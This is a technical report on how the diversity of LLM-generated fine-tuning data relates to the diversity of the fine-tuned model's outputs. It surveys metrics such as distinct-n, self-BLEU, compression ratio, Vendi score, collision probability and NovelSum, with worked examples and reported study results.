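# Diversity of training data and diversity of model outputs when fine-tuning on LLM-generated datasets

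## What is trained on what, and where diversity can be measured

A language model is a program that computes, for any text, the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) comes next. To produce text, the program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The text it starts from is the prompt, and the text it adds is the response. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different responses, and the model defines a probability distribution over them. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, picture the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, with one complete response at the end of each path.

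Developers first pretrain a large language model (LLM) on a very large body of general text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually then train it on pairs of prompts and responses to teach it to produce similar responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People used to write most of the responses, but now another LLM often writes both the prompts and the responses, producing an LLM-generated dataset. In this report, the generator is the model that writes the dataset, and the trained model is the one that learns from it. Papers also call them teacher and student, or source and target.

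In this report, "diversity" can refer to two things. Training-set diversity is the variety of the prompts and responses that a model learns from, and output diversity is the variety of what the model writes afterwards. High diversity in one does not guarantee high diversity in the other.

### Why developers use generated data

The most obvious reason to fine-tune on generated data is price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-annotated example costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. An example written by an 8-billion-parameter model and judged by a second model cost between one and two cents. Each example consisted of a prompt, two candidate responses and a verdict on which was better. The researchers used the better response for SFT and the pair for a later stage of preference training. On helpfulness tasks,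 the generated data matched or beat the human data at every budget where they tried both, but most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars. The researchers suspect the gains flattened because a single small generator wrote every example, plausibly with too little variety for each additional one to add much that was new.

LLM-generated data is also used because other data is scarce. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites the shortage of data in specialised domains and the time that human annotation takes, and *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) adds that high-quality natural text is becoming scarce. LLMs also supply text that few people would write in bulk, such as long step-by-step reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 Think, a model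 with open weights and training data, was trained at its SFT stage on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two generators.

### From the generator to the outputs

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is an early version of the pipeline that shows all its steps. The researchers began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from the hand-written tasks and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue with new ones. GPT-3 then wrote the inputs and answers for each instruction. A filter removed any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one. About 52,000 instructions and 82,000 complete examples remained, and the researchers used them to fine-tune GPT-3, the same model that had generated them.

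Later projects often use a different model to generate the data and filter for correctness as well as repetition. For *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to carry out statistical hypothesis tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 worked analyses. The developers dropped those that were malformed or disagreed with the known correct decision, then fine-tuned on the remaining 3,851. After SFT, researchers sample from the trained model by giving it new prompts and collecting its outputs. Karouzos and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 outputs for every prompt on 15 tasks.

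Diversity can be measured in the training prompts, the training responses, and the fine-tuned model's outputs. The prompts may cover many topics, formats and levels of difficulty, or few. They do not fully determine how diverse the responses are. In the *Fisher-R1* data, Claude followed the same five-step workflow every time, from a first look at the data to a conclusion, so the responses share an outline however much the tasks differ. Counting distinct topics among the prompts would not detect this shared outline. Training-set diversity includes both prompts and responses, and it is worth measuring them separately before combining them.

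The remaining place to measure diversity is in the trained model's outputs on prompts from outside the training set. These measurements depend on the tester's choices as well as the model, including the temperature, a sampling setting that at low values concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, while Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at 1. For that reason alone, their diversity figures are not comparable, even where both use the same measure.

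Training-set and output diversity are easy to confuse because one model's outputs can become another model's training responses. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, built a chain in which each new model learned from text its predecessor had written, so the variety of one model's outputs was also the variety of the next model's training responses. Outside such a chain, the two are separate quantities and raise separate research questions. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier work, including that of Guo and colleagues, measured the diversity of what trained models write, whereas their own experiments vary the diversity of the training data and measure how well the models then do the task. The two designs cannot substitute for each other, because Guo and colleagues set task performance aside to study language, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure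 how varied their models' writing became.

Task performance is separate from diversity, and researchers measure it in several ways. Banerjee and colleagues had a judge model compare each response with a reference response and counted how often the judge preferred the trained model's response. Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers where a task had them, and Zhu and colleagues computed a loss on real examples held out from training. Accuracy on single answers doesn't measure diversity, so a model that gives the same correct answer sixteen times has perfect accuracy but no output diversity.

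### What the training objective rewards

SFT works by minimising a single number. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write it as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $D$ is the training set, $x$ a prompt, and $y$ its response of $T$ tokens. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token that actually stands at position $t$, given the prompt and the part of the response before it. A token that the model considered likely costs little; one that it considered unlikely costs a lot. The average cost is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts $\theta$ to bring it down.

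The sum covers only the response tokens. Wang and colleagues gave the prompt tokens a weight of zero, and the SFT recipe in *AutoMaster* (2026), a method for automating this kind of training, likewise counts only the generator's reasoning, replies and tool calls. So the model is trained to answer the prompts but not to write them. Varied prompts widen the range of situations in which it learns to respond, but they do not by themselves teach it to give varied responses to any one prompt.

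Varied responses can teach that, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that a prompt occurs many times in the training set, and that half of its responses are "yes" and half "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$ and "no" the rest, the average cost in bits (with logarithms to base 2) is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 q - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-q)$$

The cross-entropy is about 1.74 bits at $q = 0.9$ and 1 bit, its minimum, at $q = 0.5$. It is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the data, so favouring one response more than the data does increases it. In general, the cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target distribution, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target distribution to the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) accordingly treats the KL divergence as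 excess cross-entropy. It is zero only when the model matches the target distribution exactly, including its spread. SFT therefore moves the model towards the target distribution of responses given the prompt, though with a finite dataset the model can remain narrower or wider than the target.

For an LLM-generated dataset, that target is whatever the generator produces under the developer's instructions and sampling settings, minus what the filter removes, rather than the range of responses people would give. *AutoMaster* generated its data with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o at 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A model that learned either target perfectly would still reproduce any lack of diversity in it.

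Many datasets also hold only one response per prompt, so training loss is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to that response. Xie and colleagues criticize standard SFT for this. A prompt may have several correct lines of reasoning or phrasings, and strictly imitating one of them can make the model overconfident. Any variation in the model's responses to a new prompt may survive from pretraining, or the model may have learned it from similar training prompts that received different responses.

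The formula also affects what "performance" means, because the held-out loss that Zhu and colleagues report is this same cross-entropy, computed on real text. A model whose distribution is too narrow for that text has a higher loss even if its typical response is good, a difference that accuracy would not measure.

### Pooled and per-prompt diversity

At any one place of measurement, "diversity" can still refer to two things. Pooled diversity is the variety across a whole collection of texts, whatever prompts they answer. Per-prompt diversity is the variety among several responses to the same prompt. Entropy makes the relation between them exact. The entropy of a random response $Y$ is

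$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

which is 0 bits when one response is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the same calculation done for each prompt on its own and then averaged over the prompts. The two differ by the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the response:

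$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

Pooled diversity is thus per-prompt diversity plus the variety that arises because different prompts call for different responses. In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) apply the same split to a kind of entropy that accounts for similarity between outputs, and call the two parts model-induced and prompt-induced diversity.

Suppose two prompts occur equally often and have two possible answers, a and b. In set A, one prompt always gets a and the other always gets b. In set B, each prompt gets each answer half the time.

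| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompt 1 | always a | a or b, half the time each |
| Answers to prompt 2 | always b | a or b, half the time each |
| Pooled diversity, $H(Y)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Per-prompt diversity, $H(Y \mid X)$ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Variety due to the prompts, $I(X;Y)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both sets contain a and b in equal numbers, so any measure that looks only at the pooled answers gives them the same value. But when given the same prompt sixteen times, a model that has learned set A gives the same answer every time, while a model that has learned set B has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of doing so.

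Whether high per-prompt diversity is desirable depends on the prompts. If they are "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?", with "yes" and "no" as the answers, the model from set A is always right and the model from set B is right half the time. If both prompts ask for the toss of a fair coin, in slightly different words, the model from set A gives the same result every time it sees the same wording, while the model from set B gives each result half the time, as it should.

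The same ambiguity occurs in real outputs. Jalali and colleagues compare two sets of DALL·E 3 images of a dog and a bird. One set shows many breeds generated from similar prompts, and the other shows the same dog and bird in different scenes, as the prompts specified. The second set scores as more diverse on measures that don't account for the prompts, but the first scores as more diverse on measures that do.

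Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same test prompts both times. The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the prompts, $H(X)$, so a broader set of prompts can allow more pooled diversity even if the model has not changed. Kirk and colleagues measure both kinds of diversity on one set of outputs, with 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they score each group of 16 and average the scores. For pooled diversity, they take one response from each group and score those responses together.

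Training sets are harder to examine this way because the responses that would reveal per-prompt diversity are often missing. Wang and colleagues deleted examples that had the same input but different outputs, which removes per-prompt diversity. Banerjee and colleagues had their generator respond twice to each conversation, but included only the preferred response in the SFT data. With one response per prompt, the file's per-prompt entropy is zero, however varied the generator's responses might have been. A developer who still has access to the generator can sample it several times on some of the training prompts. Otherwise, the developer can use the approach of Jalali and colleagues, which compares responses to similar prompts and so needs no repeated sampling.

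### Three links to test

Three links between these quantities need separate experiments. A researcher can test whether a more varied training set improves task performance by changing the dataset and scoring the trained model on held-out tasks. Testing whether it makes the outputs more varied requires sampling that model repeatedly on fixed prompts. Whether narrower outputs harm performance depends on the finished model and its use, and the answer may differ between arithmetic and fiction. A positive result on one link doesn't establish the others. For example, more varied prompts can raise accuracy by covering more of the task while every prompt still gets a single answer, as in set A.

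## Choosing a measure of diversity

A measure of diversity compares texts and combines the comparisons into one number, and the result depends on how it does both. Two texts can share a meaning but hardly any words, and Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical and semantic diversity moved in opposite directions in Olmo 3. The number can also depend on things other than diversity, such as the length and number of the texts.

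### Repeated words and phrases

Distinct-n is the simplest lexical measure. It counts the different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) in a text or collection and divides by the total:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The value is 1 if no n-gram occurs twice. It falls as texts get longer, because the more someone has written, the less likely the next word is to be new. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) calls the measure unfair to models that write long responses, and proposes dividing the number of different tokens by the number expected at that length. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the expected number as

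$$\mathbb{E}[N] = V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ the length of the text in tokens. This is the expected count if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a random text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 990 different ones, and a text of 100,000 tokens about 43,200. Plain distinct-1 would drop from 0.99 to 0.43 even though the source is the same, while the adjusted score would stay at 1. People use some words far more than others, so the adjustment is only approximate for real text. A simpler remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each collection before counting.

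Distinct-n also depends on whether n-grams are counted within each text or across the whole collection. If a dataset consists of one well-written paragraph copied 10,000 times, distinct-n is high within each text and close to zero across the collection.

Self-BLEU compares texts with each other. BLEU is a translation metric that scores a text by how many of its n-grams also occur in reference texts. For self-BLEU, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes, each text in a collection $S$ takes its turn with all the others as references, and the scores are averaged:

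$$\text{self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\left(s_i,\, S\setminus\{s_i\}\right)$$

Self-BLEU measures how much each text's phrasing overlaps with the other texts, so a lower value means more diversity. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. In the same paper, six models summarized 500 news articles, and every model had a self-BLEU between 0 and 0.047. Summaries of different articles share few long phrases, so the score has little room to vary. Self-BLEU is more informative for several responses to the same prompt. The groups of responses being compared should be the same size, since each extra reference gives a text more chances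 to match.

Shaib and colleagues recommend the compression ratio, which is much faster. They join all the texts into one file, compress it with the program gzip, and compute

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) means less diversity. The paper's wording sometimes inverts this ratio, so comparing published figures requires checking which definition they use. On whole instruction datasets, the ratio ranged from 2.58 for Dolly, which a company's employees wrote, to 4.19 for the machine-generated Unnatural Instructions.

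Length distorts this measure too. In the news experiment, the original articles were about four times as long as Llama-2's summaries. The articles had a ratio of 2.62 and the summaries 2.54, which made the articles look slightly more repetitive. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest, the articles' ratio fell to 2.27 and the summaries' rose to 2.96. However, truncation hides any repetition towards the end of long texts. Gzip also finds repeats only within the preceding 32 kilobytes, so the order of the texts in a large file can change the score.

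Replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing the text gives a measure of syntactic diversity. This measure showed more differences between human-written and model-written summaries than any other score in that experiment.

### Distances between embeddings

Semantic measures usually start from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs of $n$ texts:

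$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The measure is popular for both datasets and outputs, but Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, show that it becomes insensitive as diversity grows. Suppose a large collection contains $m$ equally common kinds of text, with distance 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. The mean distance is then about $1 - 1/m$. Going from 2 kinds to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

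In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding measures, including mean pairwise distance. They built series of five datasets in which only one property increased: the number of topics (variety), how evenly the texts were spread over the topics (balance), or how different the topics were from each other (disparity). A good measure should put the five in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the right order was only about half as high on Wikipedia sentences, and they advise against using it. No measure was best on all three properties. Graph entropy, which they compute from a network built over the embeddings, did best overall, and they suggest the Vendi score as the next choice.

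The results depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. Embeddings designed to represent writing style could not track topics. Su and colleagues tested only single sentences, so their rankings may not hold for long responses.

The Vendi score is an effective number: how many completely dissimilar texts would be as diverse as this collection. To compute it, put the similarity of every pair of texts into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

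$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If no two texts have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. Doubling the number of equally common, dissimilar kinds of text doubles the score but not the mean distance.

The similarity function determines how literally the effective number can be taken. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, computed embedding-based Vendi scores of about 22 and 24 for two sets of 10,000 synthetic maths problems. The scores are probably low because the embeddings of maths problems all resemble one another, not because either set contained only two dozen different problems.

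The score cannot exceed the number of texts, $n$, so comparisons need equal numbers of texts. If similarity is the inner product of embeddings with $d$ dimensions, the score cannot exceed $d$ either. Computing the score generally takes time proportional to $n^3$, but with this similarity the time falls to $d^2n$, which is practical for large datasets.

### Collisions and a worked example

Collision probability is the chance that two responses, drawn independently for the same prompt, coincide. If response $y$ has probability $p(y)$, then

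$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad N_2(p) = \frac{1}{C(p)}$$

The inverse, $N_2$, is the effective number of responses. With four equally likely responses, the collision probability is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model $q$ with its target distribution $p$ by the collision ratio:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective responses as the target. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the target.

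Suppose a model gives ten responses to one prompt, and a reader sorts them by meaning into groups of seven, two and one. The collision probability is $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$, and the effective number of responses is $1/0.54 = 1.85$. The exponential of the entropy is 2.23, which is also the Vendi score if the three meanings are treated as completely dissimilar. Suppose the target distribution gives the same three meanings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its collision probability is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$, so the collision ratio is $0.54/0.34 = 1.59$. The model is less diverse than the target, even though it produces all three meanings.

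The figures 1.85 and 2.23 differ because they weight rare responses differently. Both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

$$N_a = \left(\sum_y p(y)^a\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

At order $a = 0$, the formula counts the meanings, giving 3. As $a$ approaches 1, it gives the exponential of the entropy, 2.23, and at $a = 2$ it gives 1.85. Higher orders put more weight on common responses. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the whole family, so a published "Vendi score" may not be of order 1.

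The example also assumes that different meanings have nothing in common. If the two smaller groups have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the Vendi score falls from 2.23 to 2.15. For collision probability, Skobelev and colleagues allow for partial similarity by averaging the similarity between random pairs of responses instead of counting exact matches. This average is close to one minus mean pairwise distance, but taking its inverse avoids the insensitivity of mean pairwise distance at high diversity, so 50 equally common kinds give an effective number of 50, and 100 give 100.

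Long responses need some such adjustment. If all ten responses in the example were worded differently, exact matching would find no collisions. Exact matching works for survey answers and other short responses. Skobelev and colleagues compared the syntax trees of computer programs. A person can also sort responses by meaning, or a language model can, as in the LLM cluster score.

Small samples bias the result. Squaring the observed shares treats each response as colliding with itself, which makes the model look narrower than it is. For their survey data, Skobelev and colleagues counted only pairs of different respondents. If $m_a$ of $m$ responses fall into group $a$, the estimate is

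$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a - 1)}{m(m-1)}$$

For the 7/2/1 sample, 22 of the 45 pairs match, so the estimate is 0.49 instead of 0.54. If 4/3/3 is also a sample of ten, 12 of its 45 pairs match, and the collision ratio becomes 1.83. If 4/3/3 is the exact target distribution, its collision probability remains 0.34 and the ratio is 1.44. Ten responses to one prompt are too few to show much, so a tester needs many prompts.

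A collision ratio also requires at least two responses per prompt from the target, which many datasets don't provide.

| Measure | A higher value means | Use on a training set | Use on model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | More varied wording | Across the whole set, with equal amounts of text | Pooled or per prompt, with equal amounts of text |
| Self-BLEU | More shared wording | Only on a small subsample | Per prompt, with groups of equal size |
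| Compression ratio | More repetition | Yes, with lengths controlled | Mainly pooled, since one prompt gives little text |
| Mean pairwise distance | More spread in meaning | Poor choice | Possible, after testing the embedding model |
| Vendi score | More effective texts | Yes, with equal sample sizes | Pooled or per prompt, with equal sample sizes |
| Collision probability | Fewer effective responses | Only with several responses per prompt | Per prompt |
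| Collision ratio | A narrower model relative to the target | No, because it compares a model with a target | Per prompt, with several target responses |

### Which measures predict performance

A developer choosing between datasets mainly wants to know which will produce the better model. To test whether a diversity measure helps predict this, researchers fine-tune the same model on many datasets, score each resulting model, and correlate the scores with the datasets' measured diversity. They use Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, and Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

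An early attempt is Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*. They compared each dataset with an artificial reference of the same size, made of random points on a sphere and meant to be as diverse as possible. Their log-determinant distance is

$$\text{LDD} = \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{\det(R)}{\det(L)}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $L$ and $R$ are the similarity matrices of the dataset and the reference. The determinant shrinks as examples become more alike, so a lower distance means a more diverse dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-7b on nine instruction datasets and had GPT-4 judge the models' responses against those of an older model. The correlation between LDD and the win rate was −0.85, by both Pearson and Spearman. It appeared only when they represented each example by its gradient, the direction in which training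 on it would change the model's weights. Ordinary embeddings did not usefully predict performance.

Nine datasets are not many, and these came from different sources, so they differed in more than diversity. GPT-4 also preferred long responses. Training on the 10,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset with the longest responses, selected without any measure of diversity, gave a win rate of 39%, against 18% for a random 10,000.

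Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, ran a larger and better-controlled comparison. They made 53 datasets of exactly 10,000 examples each, most of them drawn from a pool of about 396,000 examples from three existing datasets. Some selection methods favoured examples far from each other, some spread the selection over clusters, and some chose at random. They also made deliberately low-diversity datasets by repeating between 1 and 5,000 unique examples to reach 10,000. They did not filter by quality, so that the datasets would differ mainly in diversity. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and combined each model's scores on MT-bench and AlpacaEval, both judged by GPT-4. A second experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 datasets.

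The table gives the average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations with performance. The last row is their own measure, NovelSum.

| Measure | What it computes | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Distinct-1 within each example, averaged | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | Type-token ratio adjusted for length | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log-determinant distance | Determinant of embedding similarities | 0.68 | 0.60 |
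| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance to the closest other example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sum of cosine distances | Mean pairwise distance times a constant | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | How well the dataset covers the full pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | Effective number, with more weight on rare kinds | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sum of Euclidean distances | As for cosine distances, with another distance | 0.81 | 0.51 |
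| Cluster inertia | Spread of examples around cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | Typical spread along each embedding dimension | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Partition entropy | How evenly the dataset covers clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Distances weighted by rank and local density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The poor result for lexical measures applies only to the kind Yang and colleagues tested, which calculates lexical diversity within each example and then averages it. Copying examples has no effect on this average. Datasets with a single example repeated 10,000 times had an average type-token ratio of 0.89, slightly above the 0.87 for random selections from the full pool. Yang and colleagues did not test distinct-n across a whole dataset or the compression ratio, both of which would have responded to the copying.

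Mean pairwise distance had a similar problem. It was 0.634 for both the random selections and the datasets with just 100 unique examples, although the models trained on them performed very differently (1.20 and −1.35 on the combined scale). Most pairs in the copied datasets still consist of different examples, so the zero distances between copies barely lower the mean. Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, is too sensitive to copies. One copy of each example brings it down to about zero, so it hardly distinguished datasets with 50 unique examples from datasets with 5,000.

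NovelSum is a compromise between the two. Each example $x_i$ in the dataset $\mathcal{X}$ gets a novelty score, and the scores are added up:

$$\text{NovelSum}(\mathcal{X}) = \sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{X}}\ \sum_{x_j \neq x_i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. Embed every example, using the model that is to be fine-tuned, and compute the cosine distances $d(x_i, x_j)$.
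2. For each example $x_i$, rank the others by distance. The rank $\pi_i(j)$ is 1 for the nearest, 2 for the next, and so on. With $\alpha = 1$, the nearest example has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3.
3. Find the ten nearest neighbours of each $x_j$ in the full source pool. The density $\sigma(x_j)$ is one divided by the sum of their distances, so it is high where the pool is crowded. Multiply the distance to $x_j$ by its density to the power $\beta = 0.5$.
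4. Add up the weighted distances for each example, and then for the whole dataset.

The ranking makes close neighbours count for more. Suppose an example has three others at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Leaving density aside, its novelty is $0.1 + 0.2/2 + 0.6/3 = 0.4$. If the nearest one is replaced by an exact copy of the example, novelty falls by a quarter, to 0.3, while the plain sum of distances falls by only a ninth. The density step assumes that in crowded areas such as maths and code, small differences in the embedding can still carry useful information for training.

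The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum separates realistic datasets. Nearly half of the LLaMA datasets consisted of copied examples, and a measure can raise its correlation a lot just by giving those datasets low scores. The correlation also depends on the settings, falling to 0.55 without the ranking and to 0.76 with $\beta = 1$. But NovelSum did more than detect copies. It ranked the LLaMA datasets produced by five methods of selecting from the full pool in almost the same order as their performance, and the same settings gave a correlation of 0.90 on Qwen. Selecting data to maximise NovelSum also beat random selection on AlpacaEval, by 78.1% to 75.5%. A developer needs a source pool to use NovelSum, and scores based on different pools are not comparable.

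Jung and colleagues' measure, G-Vendi, is a Vendi score computed from the gradients of a small model with half a billion parameters, which need not be the model being trained. For synthetic maths datasets of 100,000 examples, G-Vendi had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with performance on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for both the embedding-based Vendi score and mean embedding distance, and 0.74 for the entropy of two-word sequences.

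They also built two datasets for which an embedding-based measure is misleading. The first came from 10,000 example problems and only 100 personas (descriptions of people that the generator had to keep in mind), and the second from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first had more kinds of reasoning, while the second had more topics and phrasings. With 10,000 examples in each dataset, the model trained on the first reached 55% of a reference model's accuracy, against 38% for the second. G-Vendi ranked the first dataset higher (63 against 52), but the embedding-based Vendi score ranked it lower (22 against 24). Gradients therefore look like the better choice for maths. For general instruction data, NovelSum has the strongest direct evidence, though none of these studies compared it with G-Vendi.

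Su and colleagues point out that a high correlation with performance does not prove that a measure captures diversity, because the measure may track something else that helps training. One safeguard is to score resemblance to real data separately, as *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) does.

### Why success on datasets does not carry over to outputs

The training set and the outputs may need different measures of diversity. The studies above tested whether a measure predicts how well a model performs after training. A measure that predicts this well can still be bad at showing how widely the model's responses are spread, which is what someone testing outputs wants to know.

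One reason is that most of the variety in an instruction dataset lies between prompts. A measure can distinguish a cooking question from a calculus problem but still be poor at separating sixteen responses to the same question, which all lie close together in the embedding space.

The best dataset measures include assumptions about training that may not apply to model outputs. NovelSum gives extra weight to differences in crowded areas of a source pool because they may help a model learn. Outputs have no obvious source pool, and a reader may see two almost identical pieces of code as repetition even if the difference between them could help a model learn. Gradient-based measures have the same limitation, since gradients reflect what a text would teach a model, which may not match how different the text seems to a reader.

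Quality is also harder to hold constant in model outputs than in training data. Yang and colleagues removed anomalous examples and drew most of their training datasets from the same pool. But a fine-tuned model may produce garbled or irrelevant text, and Guo, Shang and Clavel warn that such text can raise the model's semantic diversity score. A tester should therefore check output quality before interpreting an increase in diversity.

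Measures of output diversity need to be tested on outputs. Researchers have checked whether scores rise with the sampling temperature or agree with human judgements. The adjusted version of distinct-n, for instance, agreed with human ratings of dialogue better than other metrics. But people struggle to judge the diversity of more than about ten sentences at once, and they tend to confuse diversity with quality.

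A developer can run a small test of a semantic diversity measure on the task at hand. For each of a few dozen prompts, the developer collects good responses, sorts them by meaning, and assembles groups of ten with known proportions of each meaning, such as 10/0/0, 7/2/1 and 4/3/3. The responses should be similar in length. A suitable measure should usually rank the 4/3/3 groups highest and the 10/0/0 groups lowest. If it doesn't, the developer can try another embedding model, or sort the responses by meaning and use collision probability.

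## Generating a more varied training set

The simplest way to generate a dataset is to send the same request, such as "write a maths problem and solve it", a thousand times. The model writes each response without access to its earlier ones. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) attributes repetition in large generated datasets to this lack of memory, because separate batches keep returning to the most likely outputs. Even if all its ideas were equally likely, the model would eventually run out of new ones. With 200 ideas for a problem, a thousand requests would produce about 199 of them, and the next thousand would add only one more.

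Real generators produce some outputs much more often than others. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and that 59% of the stories in one dataset from GPT-4 began with "Once upon a time".

### Why the same request gets the same answer

Most developers generate data with an instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow instructions. That training often uses human ratings of responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these ratings are an important cause of the repetition, because people favour familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the more typical response, meaning the one to which a pretrained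 model gave a higher probability.

Suppose this bias adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the true reward $r(x,y)$ of a response, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model, and suppose $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from that model. The best possible result of training is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

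The exponential is the same for equally good responses, so training raises their original probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which is greater than 1. With $\gamma = 3$, three equally good jokes that started at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up at 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 after renormalizing.

### Raising the temperature

A higher sampling temperature looks like the obvious fix. It changes the probability of each possible next token $v$ to

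$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

so a temperature $T$ above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. At many points in a text several words would do equally well, and a higher temperature spreads the draws among them. Repeated answers to one request therefore come out in different words.

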